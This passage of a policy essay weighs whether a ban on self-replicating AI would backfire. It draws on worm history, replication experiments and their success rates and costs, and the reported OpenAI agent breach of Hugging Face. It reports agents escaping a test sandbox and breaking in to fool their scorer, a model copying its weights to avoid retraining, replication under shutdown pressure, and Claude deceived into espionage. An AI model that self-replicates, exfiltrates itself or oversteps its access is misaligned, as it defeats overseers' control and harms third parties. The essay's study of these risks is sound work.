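Criminal law probably did not drive out the harmless virus writers and leave the dangerous ones, because that change came long after the laws. The United States outlawed this conduct in 1986 and Britain in 1990, and hobbyists in both countries went on writing viruses through the following decade. In 2000 Gordon found little sign that well-publicised arrests had discouraged virus writers.

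Profit fits the timing better. In the early 2000s, spammers and criminals who stole bank passwords began paying for access to infected computers. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, later made it much easier to collect ransoms. None of these opportunities arose because hobbyists had left. Hobbyists gave their worms away, so their departure, unlike the closing of breweries in 1920, left no unserved customers and raised no prices.

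Governments had their own reasons to write worms. Stuxnet was a way to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. The people who wrote Stuxnet had little to fear from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and they would very likely have written it even if that law had never existed.

Law probably helped end worm-writing as a hobby. The 2004 arrests showed that amateurs could be found, and a $250,000 reward made it dangerous to boast to friends. But that August, Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on a firewall by default, which made simple worms much less likely to succeed. By then, young programmers who liked breaking things could also find paid security work. These changes happened around the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

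The exit of amateurs could have helped criminals in one way, by reducing competition for machines. Netsky deleted rival worms and Mirai shut out competitors on the devices it captured, so fewer amateur worms would have left more computers for everyone else. This would count as entry in the strict sense, but the effect must be small compared with that of a market for stolen bank details.

The law probably had its greatest effect on which victims and countries criminals chose. Conficker avoided Ukrainian computers, which makes sense if its creators lived in Ukraine and wanted the local police to have no complaints to investigate. A criminal who does this has adapted to weak enforcement abroad and has no reason to stop unless other countries' police can reach him.

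The worm ban seems to have somewhat raised the share of unscrupulous people among those who spread worms, but to have drawn in very few new ones. This evidence is limited because worms have been illegal for almost as long as the internet has existed, so there is no earlier legal period to compare. But self-replicating AI, like worms, has almost no lawful business use, so a ban would leave few customers for outlaws to take over from lawful suppliers.

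### Which authors did the most damage?

If the slogan is right about worms, the criminals and governments who remained should do far more damage than the students did. The estimates below are rough. Most come from governments and consultancies that added up repair costs and lost working time, using methods that differ from case to case.

| Worm or virus | Author | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
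| Morris worm, 1988 | Graduate student | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Melissa, 1999 | Programmer, for his own amusement | More than $80 million |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Student | Often put at about $10 billion |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | United States and Israel, reportedly | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, according to the US and UK | About $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia, according to the US and UK | About $10 billion |

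The student who wrote the ILOVEYOU worm to get free internet access did about as much financial damage as Russian military intelligence did with its 2017 worm. Only about 400 million people were online when ILOVEYOU spread, compared with more than 3.5 billion in 2017, so the financial damage per internet user was roughly nine times as high. Even if the ILOVEYOU estimate is several times too high, the gap in damage between amateurs and governments is much smaller than one would expect from their resources.

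The cost figures don't capture the different kind of harm that a government can do with a worm built to destroy things. ILOVEYOU overwrote pictures and other files, but most of its cost came from shutting down email systems and cleaning up. NotPetya permanently disabled much of the computer network at the shipping company Maersk and stopped port terminals around the world. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel around 19,000 appointments.

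But the most restrained worm on the list, Stuxnet, also came from governments. It spread to about 100,000 computers and harmed almost none of them, because its programmers designed it to act only on equipment like Iran's. They also gave it an expiry date. Knowing that a government wrote a worm is therefore little help in judging how dangerous it is.

Criminals have a reason to avoid worms. A program that spreads by itself attracts investigators, and it may hit a hospital or a company in the criminal's own country, which brings police attention. The WannaCry worm collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. Most ransomware gangs now choose their victims and break in one at a time. The Conficker worm's creators controlled one of the largest collections of infected machines ever assembled but did little with it, possibly because too many people were watching.

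The comparison suffers from selection bias, because people remember ILOVEYOU but not the thousands of amateur viruses that barely spread. The typical amateur program did almost no harm. But a few releases cause most of the damage from self-copying programs, and an author doesn't need great skill or bad intentions to write one. This makes hL in the inequality higher for amateurs than their typical conduct suggests, which favours a ban that persuades them to stop.

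### Palisade's replication tests

An ordinary worm is small and will run on almost anything, but self-replicating AI needs more powerful computers and the skill to install a model on them. Until 2026, published experiments had tested breaking into a computer and copying a model as separate tasks, so it was unclear whether any model could do both in sequence.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers instructed AI agents to take over a second machine on a closed network and set up a working copy of a model there. The agents worked without human help after the first instruction. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

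| Model | Which model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |

The Qwen models are Alibaba's open-weight models, and the number after the hyphen is the parameter count in billions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own parameters, so the researchers gave them Qwen's files to copy. The two models' results measure skill at the task but don't count as self-replication, because they copied a different, weaker model.

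Air and colleagues prefer the success rates that exclude refusals. These are also more relevant for outlaws, because a person who holds an open-weight model can remove its refusal behaviour. But the samples are small. The 33 per cent rate for Qwen3.6-27B is based on 16 successes in 48 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 47 per cent.

Success rates rose quickly between generations, from 6 per cent of runs for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 nine months later. For several models, breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs it attempted, but only six ended with a working copy. Most of the failures came late, while it was transferring the model or getting it to run. Those are ordinary engineering problems, and AI companies are constantly trying to make their models better at solving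 them.

### A chain across four machines

For a population of copies to grow, each copy has to be able to make more. When Air and colleagues used copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the attackers in the next round, 9 per cent of second-round runs and 6 per cent of third-round runs succeeded, again excluding refusals. The targets differed from round to round, so harder targets may explain part of the fall.

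The researchers also ran one chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine. It set up a copy on the second, which set up one on the third, which set up one on the fourth, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued. This shows that a chain is possible, but one run isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If each link worked independently one time in three, as in the main test, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three.

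A real population of copies wouldn't depend on one unbroken chain, however. It grows if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, growth requires

n·p > 1

At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs more than three attempts, and at 6 per cent it needs 17 or more. Air and colleagues say each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that survived for one day could make enough attempts at either rate. Low reliability would therefore slow a replicator but not necessarily stop it, as long as it could find enough suitable machines.

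The experiment did not require the AI to find its own targets. The instruction named the target, and the researchers had arranged for that name to lead to the next machine at every stage of the chain. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. Only a small share of servers on the internet have such processors.

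The targets were also deliberately easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness, a stored login that real websites rarely expose, and none of the monitoring that a company would normally use. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. A transfer of about 119 gigabytes, the size of the largest Qwen model in the tests, is also easy to notice on a monitored network.

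These criticisms limit how well the percentages apply to the real world, where the success rate against a typical company would be far lower. They do less to weaken the finding that a model can install itself and pass the task on. Someone who already knows how to break into servers could handle the break-in.

### What it costs to run a replicator

The smaller Qwen models in the Palisade experiments ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The largest ran on two newer H100s, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. A month of continuous use would cost about $700 to $1,400 for the smaller models and $3,600 to $5,800 for the largest. Air and colleagues say the two smaller Qwen3.6 models fit the size range for high-end consumer graphics cards, so someone with an expensive gaming computer might not need to rent anything.

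These figures cover only the first machine. After that, the replicator uses other people's hardware and electricity. A group led from the University of Toronto built a worm that works this way. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report that it spread across a test network of Windows, Linux and smaller household-type devices, running open-weight models on the machines it captured. They put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero. The worm used no AI company's service, so no company could have refused its requests or closed its account.

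The attacker pays nothing for computing, but has to spend time preparing the worm and risks prison, both of which matter to most people who might consider it. Neither the time nor the risk grows much with the number of copies, so the economics favour the attacker once the worm works.

### Anthropic's television boxes

If a replicator needs data-centre processors, defenders could concentrate on guarding those. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman investigated whether cheap household devices would be enough and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across them.

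According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, or around $825 in total, and split Gemma, a Google model with about 25 billion parameters, across them. The model ran, but very slowly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a post that mocks the study but gives more of its detail than most news reports, puts the speed at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of one, so a page of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and a 100,000-token job would take three days.

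Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number, whereas some ordinary worms have spread around the world in minutes or hours. If a group of 15 infected devices doubled every three days and nobody removed any, it would pass a million in about seven weeks. Defenders would have those weeks to look for signs of it and react. TechRadar mentions model files of several gigabytes arriving on newly infected devices, and unusual traffic between machines. A replicator that tried to hide these signs would have to spread even more slowly.

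A conventional worm runs only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for. In another test, Zhou and Freeman found that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. According to TechRadar, the nine included Apple computers and powerful gaming graphics cards, so the result is weaker evidence about television boxes than the eight-in-nine figure suggests. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each generation of Qwen copies read notes left by earlier ones, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation.

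In the hardest test, a model had to complete the full cycle of finding a device, getting onto it, installing a model and repeating the process. Of the open-weight models Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2 did so, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also reports. According to Freedom Bunker, GLM-5.2 reached all eight test devices in four of five trials.

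That result depended on large simplifications. The researchers had removed security measures, which made getting onto each device trivial, and Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model, made by Meta, on each device. Like Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests, it spread something other than itself. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

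### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say that small replicators carrying their own parameters may be possible soon after. Some news reports made stronger claims. For instance, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* predicts that small models will replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

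The date is plausible for matching the test score, because models that fit on consumer graphics chips have followed the best models closely. But the test removes security measures, so matching that score would not show that a model could spread through people's home computers.

Palisade's results complicate the forecast in the other direction. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, had completed a whole cycle in May, on server hardware and with a named target. Anthropic found that models of that size still made mistakes when combining the steps. The two studies set different tasks on different machines, so both results can be right. A small model can already replicate where it finds a good graphics processor, and Anthropic's prediction concerns the much larger number of places that lack one.

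No independent confirmation of the forecast seems to have appeared by the end of October 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, describes the threat as less novel than it seems. Worms have infected household devices for years. Mirai did so in 2016 without AI, and Cybernews reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices it covered in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. An AI model would add the ability to handle devices the worm's author had never seen and to change approach when defenders respond.

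Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that open models are dangerous. That makes independent replication more valuable, but it isn't a strong reason to disbelieve the results, since the Toronto and Palisade experiments support the same conclusion and Anthropic itself describes small models as still unreliable in its post.

### Do AI systems try to replicate by themselves?

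In every experiment above, a person told the model to spread. Whether a model would spread without being told to affects who the possible culprits are.

The best long-run figures come from AISI, the British institute that built RepliBench. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, as showing that measured replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This score measures success on separate tasks, not the chance of completing them all. If replication took five independent steps and a model managed each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in about 8 per cent of attempts. AISI cautions that a model that succeeds at the separate tasks may still fail at the whole process. When AISI first tested seven leading models, none could do every part. They were generally good at obtaining computing power and worse at setting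 up copies and keeping access to the machines.

According to Air and colleagues, AISI also saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' ability rose. Other researchers have provoked such behaviour under special conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its parameters elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

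AISI's finding is reassuring about 2025, but models have become more capable and more persistent since then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. That incident was not self-replication, but it makes the absence of spontaneous replication attempts in earlier tests weaker evidence about what current models would do.

An AI system acting for itself would also face obstacles that a human outlaw does not. The most capable models are closed, so one of them would first have to steal its own parameter files from a well-guarded company, then find the expensive hardware needed to run them. There is no public evidence that any has done this. For now, the most likely self-replicating AI is an open-weight model that a person has deliberately launched.

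### Who has the means now

Almost anyone with some technical skill can afford to start a self-replicating AI. The model is free, the software that turns it into an agent is open-source, and suitable hardware costs a dollar or two an hour. This group includes the people who wrote worms in the 1990s, as well as people who couldn't have written one, because the model now does some of the programming. A lone individual's attempt would probably fail to spread past its first few machines, but we shouldn't rely on that, because ILOVEYOU was written by one person and spread to millions of computers.

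Organised criminals are better placed to keep a replicator going because they already know how to break into other people's computers, and some already control huge numbers of them. The 1.8 million devices in the Kimwolf botnet could in theory be divided into 120,000 groups of 15, the size of Anthropic's. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expects such people to use AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack before anyone sees a model moving around the internet by itself. Even criminals who could run a replicator might not want a program they can't control.

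Governments with hacking units have everything the criminals have, plus undisclosed software flaws and as many data-centre processors as they want to buy. They have also been willing to release worms. Russia, North Korea, the United States and Israel could each very probably build a replicator today that works against much harder targets than those Palisade used. Poorer governments could start with the same free models as everyone else.

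The companies that train the leading models are the best equipped to run self-replicating AI, because they hold the parameters of systems like Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successors. They are also the most likely to obey a ban. If one of their models escaped during a test, it would be a far more capable replicator than any an outlaw could assemble from downloads.

Nobody is publicly known to have kept a self-replicating model running on the open internet while others tried to remove it. The experiments suggest that the necessary skill is developing faster than suitable hardware is becoming available. Servers with good graphics processors are still scarce, and cheap devices still run models slowly.

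## Whether those who would still run self-replicating AI are worse than those who stop

The slogan about outlaws assumes that people who obey a ban are careful and people who break it are dangerous. Both assumptions are only partly true for self-replicating AI. Many people who could start a replicator don't want to, and some who would try couldn't control it.

The harm an actor would do depends on what they want from self-replicating AI, whether they keep a way to stop the copies, how carefully they test, how capable they are and who can hold them to account. The answers in the table are rough judgements, and people within each group vary widely. A ban would probably stop most members of the first four groups, but the last four would probably carry on.

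| Actor | What they want from copies | Way to stop them | Testing | Capability | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Test results | Yes, on their own servers | Extensive, with serious lapses | Highest | Courts, regulators, customers |
| Security researchers | Evidence about the risks | Yes, usually beyond the agent's reach | Careful | Moderate to high | Universities, employers, courts |
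| Companies whose agents add copies under load | Enough capacity for customers | Yes, if they keep track of the copies | Mostly for reliability | Moderate | Customers, courts |
| Hobbyists | Amusement, learning | Often only on the first machine | Little | Low | Police, if they can find them |
| Criminal groups | Money | Usually | For whether it works | Moderate to high | Police in some countries |
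| Intelligence services | Information, sabotage | Usually | Often thorough, worse in a hurry | High | Mainly their own governments |
| Developers of ownerless agents | Profit or an experiment | Sometimes none, by design | Little | Low so far | Unclear once the agent pays its own way |
| People who want AI free of human control | Copies that nobody controls | None, on purpose | Little reason to test for safety | Mostly low | Police, if they can find them |

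In the table, the actors likely to stop and those likely to continue differ most in accountability, as expected, since people a court can reach have more reason to obey. The two groups overlap in the other columns. The most capable actors are among those likely to stop, so a laboratory could do more harm by mistake than a hobbyist could do on purpose.

### How careful the laboratories were in 2026

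The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of how carefully a leading laboratory tests its models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two months of warnings. In May, agents that were meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the people on call said it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. The responders took the store offline, blocked the known routes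 and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the following day and began containing it, 12 days after the agents had got out. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

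Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An error in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to find the answers.

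The researchers who did the outside review had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove information that wasn't public. They also didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response. But a company has little reason to invent missed warnings, so OpenAI's account of those is probably true or even generous to itself.

Of the five points, OpenAI did badly on testing and much better on control and accountability. It owned the computers, so it could shut the models down once it understood what was happening. It published an account and let outsiders examine the records. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI also faced a possible criminal investigation. A gang with the same model would have published nothing and might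 have left it running.

Other laboratories besides OpenAI had such problems. Anthropic's models had got into three organisations' systems without authorisation, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The count doesn't measure how serious each incident was, but with so many it is hard to attribute the Hugging Face break-in to one company's bad luck.

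These incidents raise the estimate of hL, the harm from each unit of lawful activity, but only for some bans. A narrow ban on running self-replicating AI wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking and they didn't install themselves on Hugging Face's machines. A law like the Sanders and Casar bill, which covers systems that can hack their way around restrictions, might have stopped the test.

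### Researchers, ordinary companies and hobbyists

Academic researchers can be more careful than a company running tens of thousands of agents at once. Guan and colleagues in Toronto built an AI worm and ran it inside virtual machines (simulated computers). The worm was trying to gain full control of those machines, so it could have disabled any off switch inside them. The researchers therefore put the firewall and other controls in the underlying system, which the worm couldn't alter. This precaution was justified, because the worm rewrote its own code several times after failing to break in or copy itself. OpenAI also had controls outside its agents' machines, but they depended on a shared service with undiscovered flaws, which shows that good design can reduce the risk of an escape without eliminating it.

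Companies that let an agent add copies of itself when demand rises can end up running self-replicating AI without meaning to, because they lose track of the copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. They use resources and take actions that nobody oversees, but for which the organisation remains responsible.

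An instruction to keep a service running could also lead an agent to make copies its owner never wanted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for this by giving agents a service to maintain while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. To obey a ban, a company would have to set clear limits on where its agents could start copies. It would still use agents but would cause less harm with them. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it includes only the lawful activity that ends.

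Hobbyists vary the most. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an early agent running on one of OpenAI's models, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted some threatening tweets and achieved nothing. The user may have been joking, but the same joke with a more capable agent could do real damage, and someone who tries it for fun may not check whether it is legal. Most hobbyists, though, have jobs and reputations to protect and would probably switch to another project if this one were banned. Persuading even amateurs to stop is worthwhile because they can do serious damage, as the ILOVEYOU worm showed.

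### Criminals and spies usually want control

Most ransomware gangs already avoid worms, and a self-replicating AI that picks its own targets and can't take new orders would suit them no better. Criminals will test whether a tool works but have little reason to test whether it is safe for strangers. They do, however, have a selfish reason to want an off switch.

OpenAI expects attackers to copy what its agents did and use large groups of cooperating agents on purpose. That seems likely, but the attackers wouldn't need self-replicating AI. They could start several hundred agents themselves, on computers they had rented or already hijacked, and keep control of all of them. A ban on replication would barely affect attackers who worked this way.

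The best-documented use of AI agents by spies fits the same pattern. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company detected and stopped. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the attackers got Anthropic's model Claude to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

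The spies automated the labour, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. The campaign also ran on a closed model, which let Anthropic cut the attackers off. A spy who wanted to avoid that could switch to an open-weight model but would still have no use for copies running outside the operation, since each one might expose it. Most of the public details come from Anthropic, which can see what an attacker asks its model to do but knows much less about the attacker's plans.

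Governments may give up some control when they feel threatened. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military rivalry pushes states to field autonomous hacking agents before fully testing them. A small state might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. Such a weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy can't easily switch it off, so its designers would have reason to let it copy itself widely. Dubber and Lazar also warn against giving these agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to contain them.

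They know of no public evidence that any state has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Stuxnet suggests that a patient government can be careful, but NotPetya suggests that one at odds with its neighbour may not be. Even a well-controlled weapon can do terrible harm to its target. For the comparison with lawful actors, this means that control makes the harm from spies easier to predict and negotiate over, but not necessarily small.

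### Agents with no owner

Some developers set out to build agents that no one can switch off. The most thorough review of the idea is *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), from IC3, a group of academic and industry researchers who study cryptocurrencies. It calls such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents" and describes two ways they could arise. Somebody could launch one deliberately, or an agent built to provide an ordinary service could escape its restrictions and copy itself.

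An AI agent can't open a bank account, but it can control a cryptocurrency wallet, because all it needs is the wallet's secret key. Developers can also put rules for handling money into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) notes that once a smart contract is running, even its creator can't change the code. A developer who regrets launching one may therefore be unable to withdraw it.

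Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to survive without a sponsor. Its expected income, E[R], has to cover its operating cost, C:

E[R] ≥ C

It also has to start new copies faster than other people remove the old ones:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The second condition is n·p > 1 expressed as rates. An agent that meets only the first condition depends on a host that can shut it down, no matter how much money the agent has.

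Whether the developer keeps any control depends largely on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can then cut off their funds by emptying it. Each copy can have its own wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. Or each copy can keep everything, which leaves the developer with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they make the developer money. A greedy developer is therefore likely to be safer than an idealistic one, at least at first. But a greedy developer can also have a reason to make agents less dependent on any one platform, since such agents keep earning when a platform suspends their accounts.

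So far these agents are bad at supporting themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects on which even leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard in 2025, though models have improved since. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One cheap model is claimed to cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work, which would leave very little of that $200 to pay for copies. Existing projects that let agents hold money or reproduce have mostly relied on selling joke cryptocurrencies.

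Marketing also exaggerates the field. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten projects that offer AI investment agents and found that most of the agents did not trade by themselves. Five only gave advice or simulated trades.

Some people in this field think hard about safety. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose identity is tied to a key on a public blockchain, along with several planned extensions. Each extension looks manageable alone, but together they would produce an agent that earns its own money, copies itself and has no single operator who can halt it. The paper therefore treats a mechanism for voting to pause the agent as a precondition for letting it earn and copy itself. Developers who reason like this are more likely than most to obey a ban. Those who remained would then be less thoughtful on average, but only because the more thoughtful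 developers in one small group had left.

### Agents that copy only a few text files

An ownerless agent can copy itself without copying a model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular in early 2026, gets its personality, instructions and memory from a few text files that may total around 50 kilobytes. The largest model in Palisade's tests was more than two million times that size. Anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw's software, and the agent sends its questions to a model running on a company's servers. To copy itself, the agent rents or borrows a server, installs OpenClaw there and spends about a second sending the files.

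It is unclear whether this counts as self-replicating AI, as it is for a worm that sends queries to a model elsewhere. A ban that left these agents out would miss the kind most amateurs could manage. It would also miss a form of evolution, because files that happen to help an agent spread would become more common even if nobody planned it.

A hosting company can stop a self-replicating agent by closing its server, and the company that runs the model can refuse its requests. The agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, but it then needs more skill or better hardware. For now, the likely damage resembles that of an ordinary computer virus, with spam, fraud and stolen computing time. Lawful firms could prevent most of this damage, and they would follow a ban that specified what to look for.

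Money is another weak point. Allen and colleagues explain that American financial rules apply mainly to the businesses where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly might never use one. They doubt anyone could identify the legally responsible operator if no human directs the payments. But they point out that agents' payment systems overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which track the dollar, and that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze them and have done so when governments asked. An agent could avoid this by using a currency without an issuer, but its income would be more volatile.

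### People who want AI to be free

A few people would release a replicator because they think a capable AI has a right to run without an owner, or because they want to see what it would do. They want an AI that nobody controls, which criminals and spies try to avoid. They are the worst group in the table on control, since an off switch would defeat their purpose.

People who would still run self-replicating AI needn't be bad. Someone who believes that deleting an AI system is like killing a person may act out of conscience, like a scientist who continues forbidden research to save lives. Their case resembles the unilateralist's curse. Good intentions don't reduce hU here and may raise it, because someone who thinks the release is right won't help reverse it.

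Qu and colleagues argue that legal risk may not deter people who act from ideology, curiosity or malice, especially when launching an agent costs little. They say regulation would reduce the number of compliant projects without ruling out anonymous ones. This is probably true, but it gives no reason to expect a ban to increase the number of anonymous projects. A ban might attract a few people who like to defy authority, but it might equally deter the friends, hosts and donors they would need. There is no good evidence either way.

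### When the AI system has no human sponsor

The slogan's distinction between law-abiding actors and outlaws doesn't apply to a system that copies itself without anyone wanting it to. The system can't go to prison, and a fine has no effect on it unless somebody can seize its funds. A legal penalty can only influence the people around it.

A ban can make self-replicating AI less likely to appear. The most dangerous system would probably come from a laboratory, so a ban that led laboratories to test on sealed networks and stop a run at the first alert would reduce this risk even if every criminal ignored it. After an escape, the outcome depends on hosting companies, model providers and the firms that issue stablecoins. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and, in sensitive settings, checking that a customer is human. Governments could also require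 licences for AI copying.

In many cases, a person or company would still be responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a self-sustaining population of copies as being at the limit of what the organisation that deployed the original can govern, because nobody has the authority to shut down every machine the copies might reach. This is a reason to intervene with the organisation before launch, while it can still switch the system off.

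### How much outlaws could grow before a ban backfires

Putting invented figures into the inequality shows how much these differences between actors matter. Suppose that in a year without a ban, 40 lawful projects would run or test replicators and outlaws would run four. Each lawful project does 1 unit of harm a year on average, mostly through the risk of an accident. The ban exempts four defensive research projects and ends the other 36. Nine of those resume abroad and do the same harm there, so the ban avoids 27 units of harm a year.

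Write D for the harm the ban avoids. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the growth in outlaw activity at which the ban stops helping:

r = [1 + D/(U·hU)]/k − 1

| Invented figures | Outlaws few and controlled | Outlaws few and reckless | Ban also stops defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlaw harm without a ban (U·hU) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 50 = 200 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Lawful harm avoided (D) | 27 | 27 | 30 |
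| Change in harm per outlaw project (k) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Break-even growth in outlaw activity (r) | 225% | 13.5% | 75% |

If the outlaws are few and controlled, like most criminals and spies, the number of outlaw projects could more than triple before the ban did harm. Nothing in the history of computer worms suggests an influx anywhere near that large.

If the outlaws are few and reckless, one new project would be enough to cancel the ban's benefit, because going from four projects to five is growth of 25 per cent, which is above the break-even level. If having to hide made each outlaw project a fifth less harmful (k = 0.8), break-even growth would rise to 42 per cent, and the ban would still reduce harm after one new project. The people who best fit this scenario today, such as the developers of ownerless agents, are mostly too incompetent to do 50 times the harm of a laboratory accident.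 Better open-weight models could enable them to do that much harm even if their own skills did not improve.

The third scenario uses the controlled outlaws again but removes the exemption for research. The ban then avoids slightly more harm from lawful projects, 30 units instead of 27, because the four defensive projects also carried some risk. But without the defensive work, each outlaw project becomes twice as harmful, and the break-even growth falls from 225 to 75 per cent. If the outlaws were also reckless, they would have to shrink by more than 42 per cent to keep total harm where it was.

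The Hugging Face break-in shows how a rule can accidentally hamper defenders. The company's staff first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish responders from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. A law against possessing capable open-weight models could have taken away that option, but a ban on running self-replicating AI would not have.

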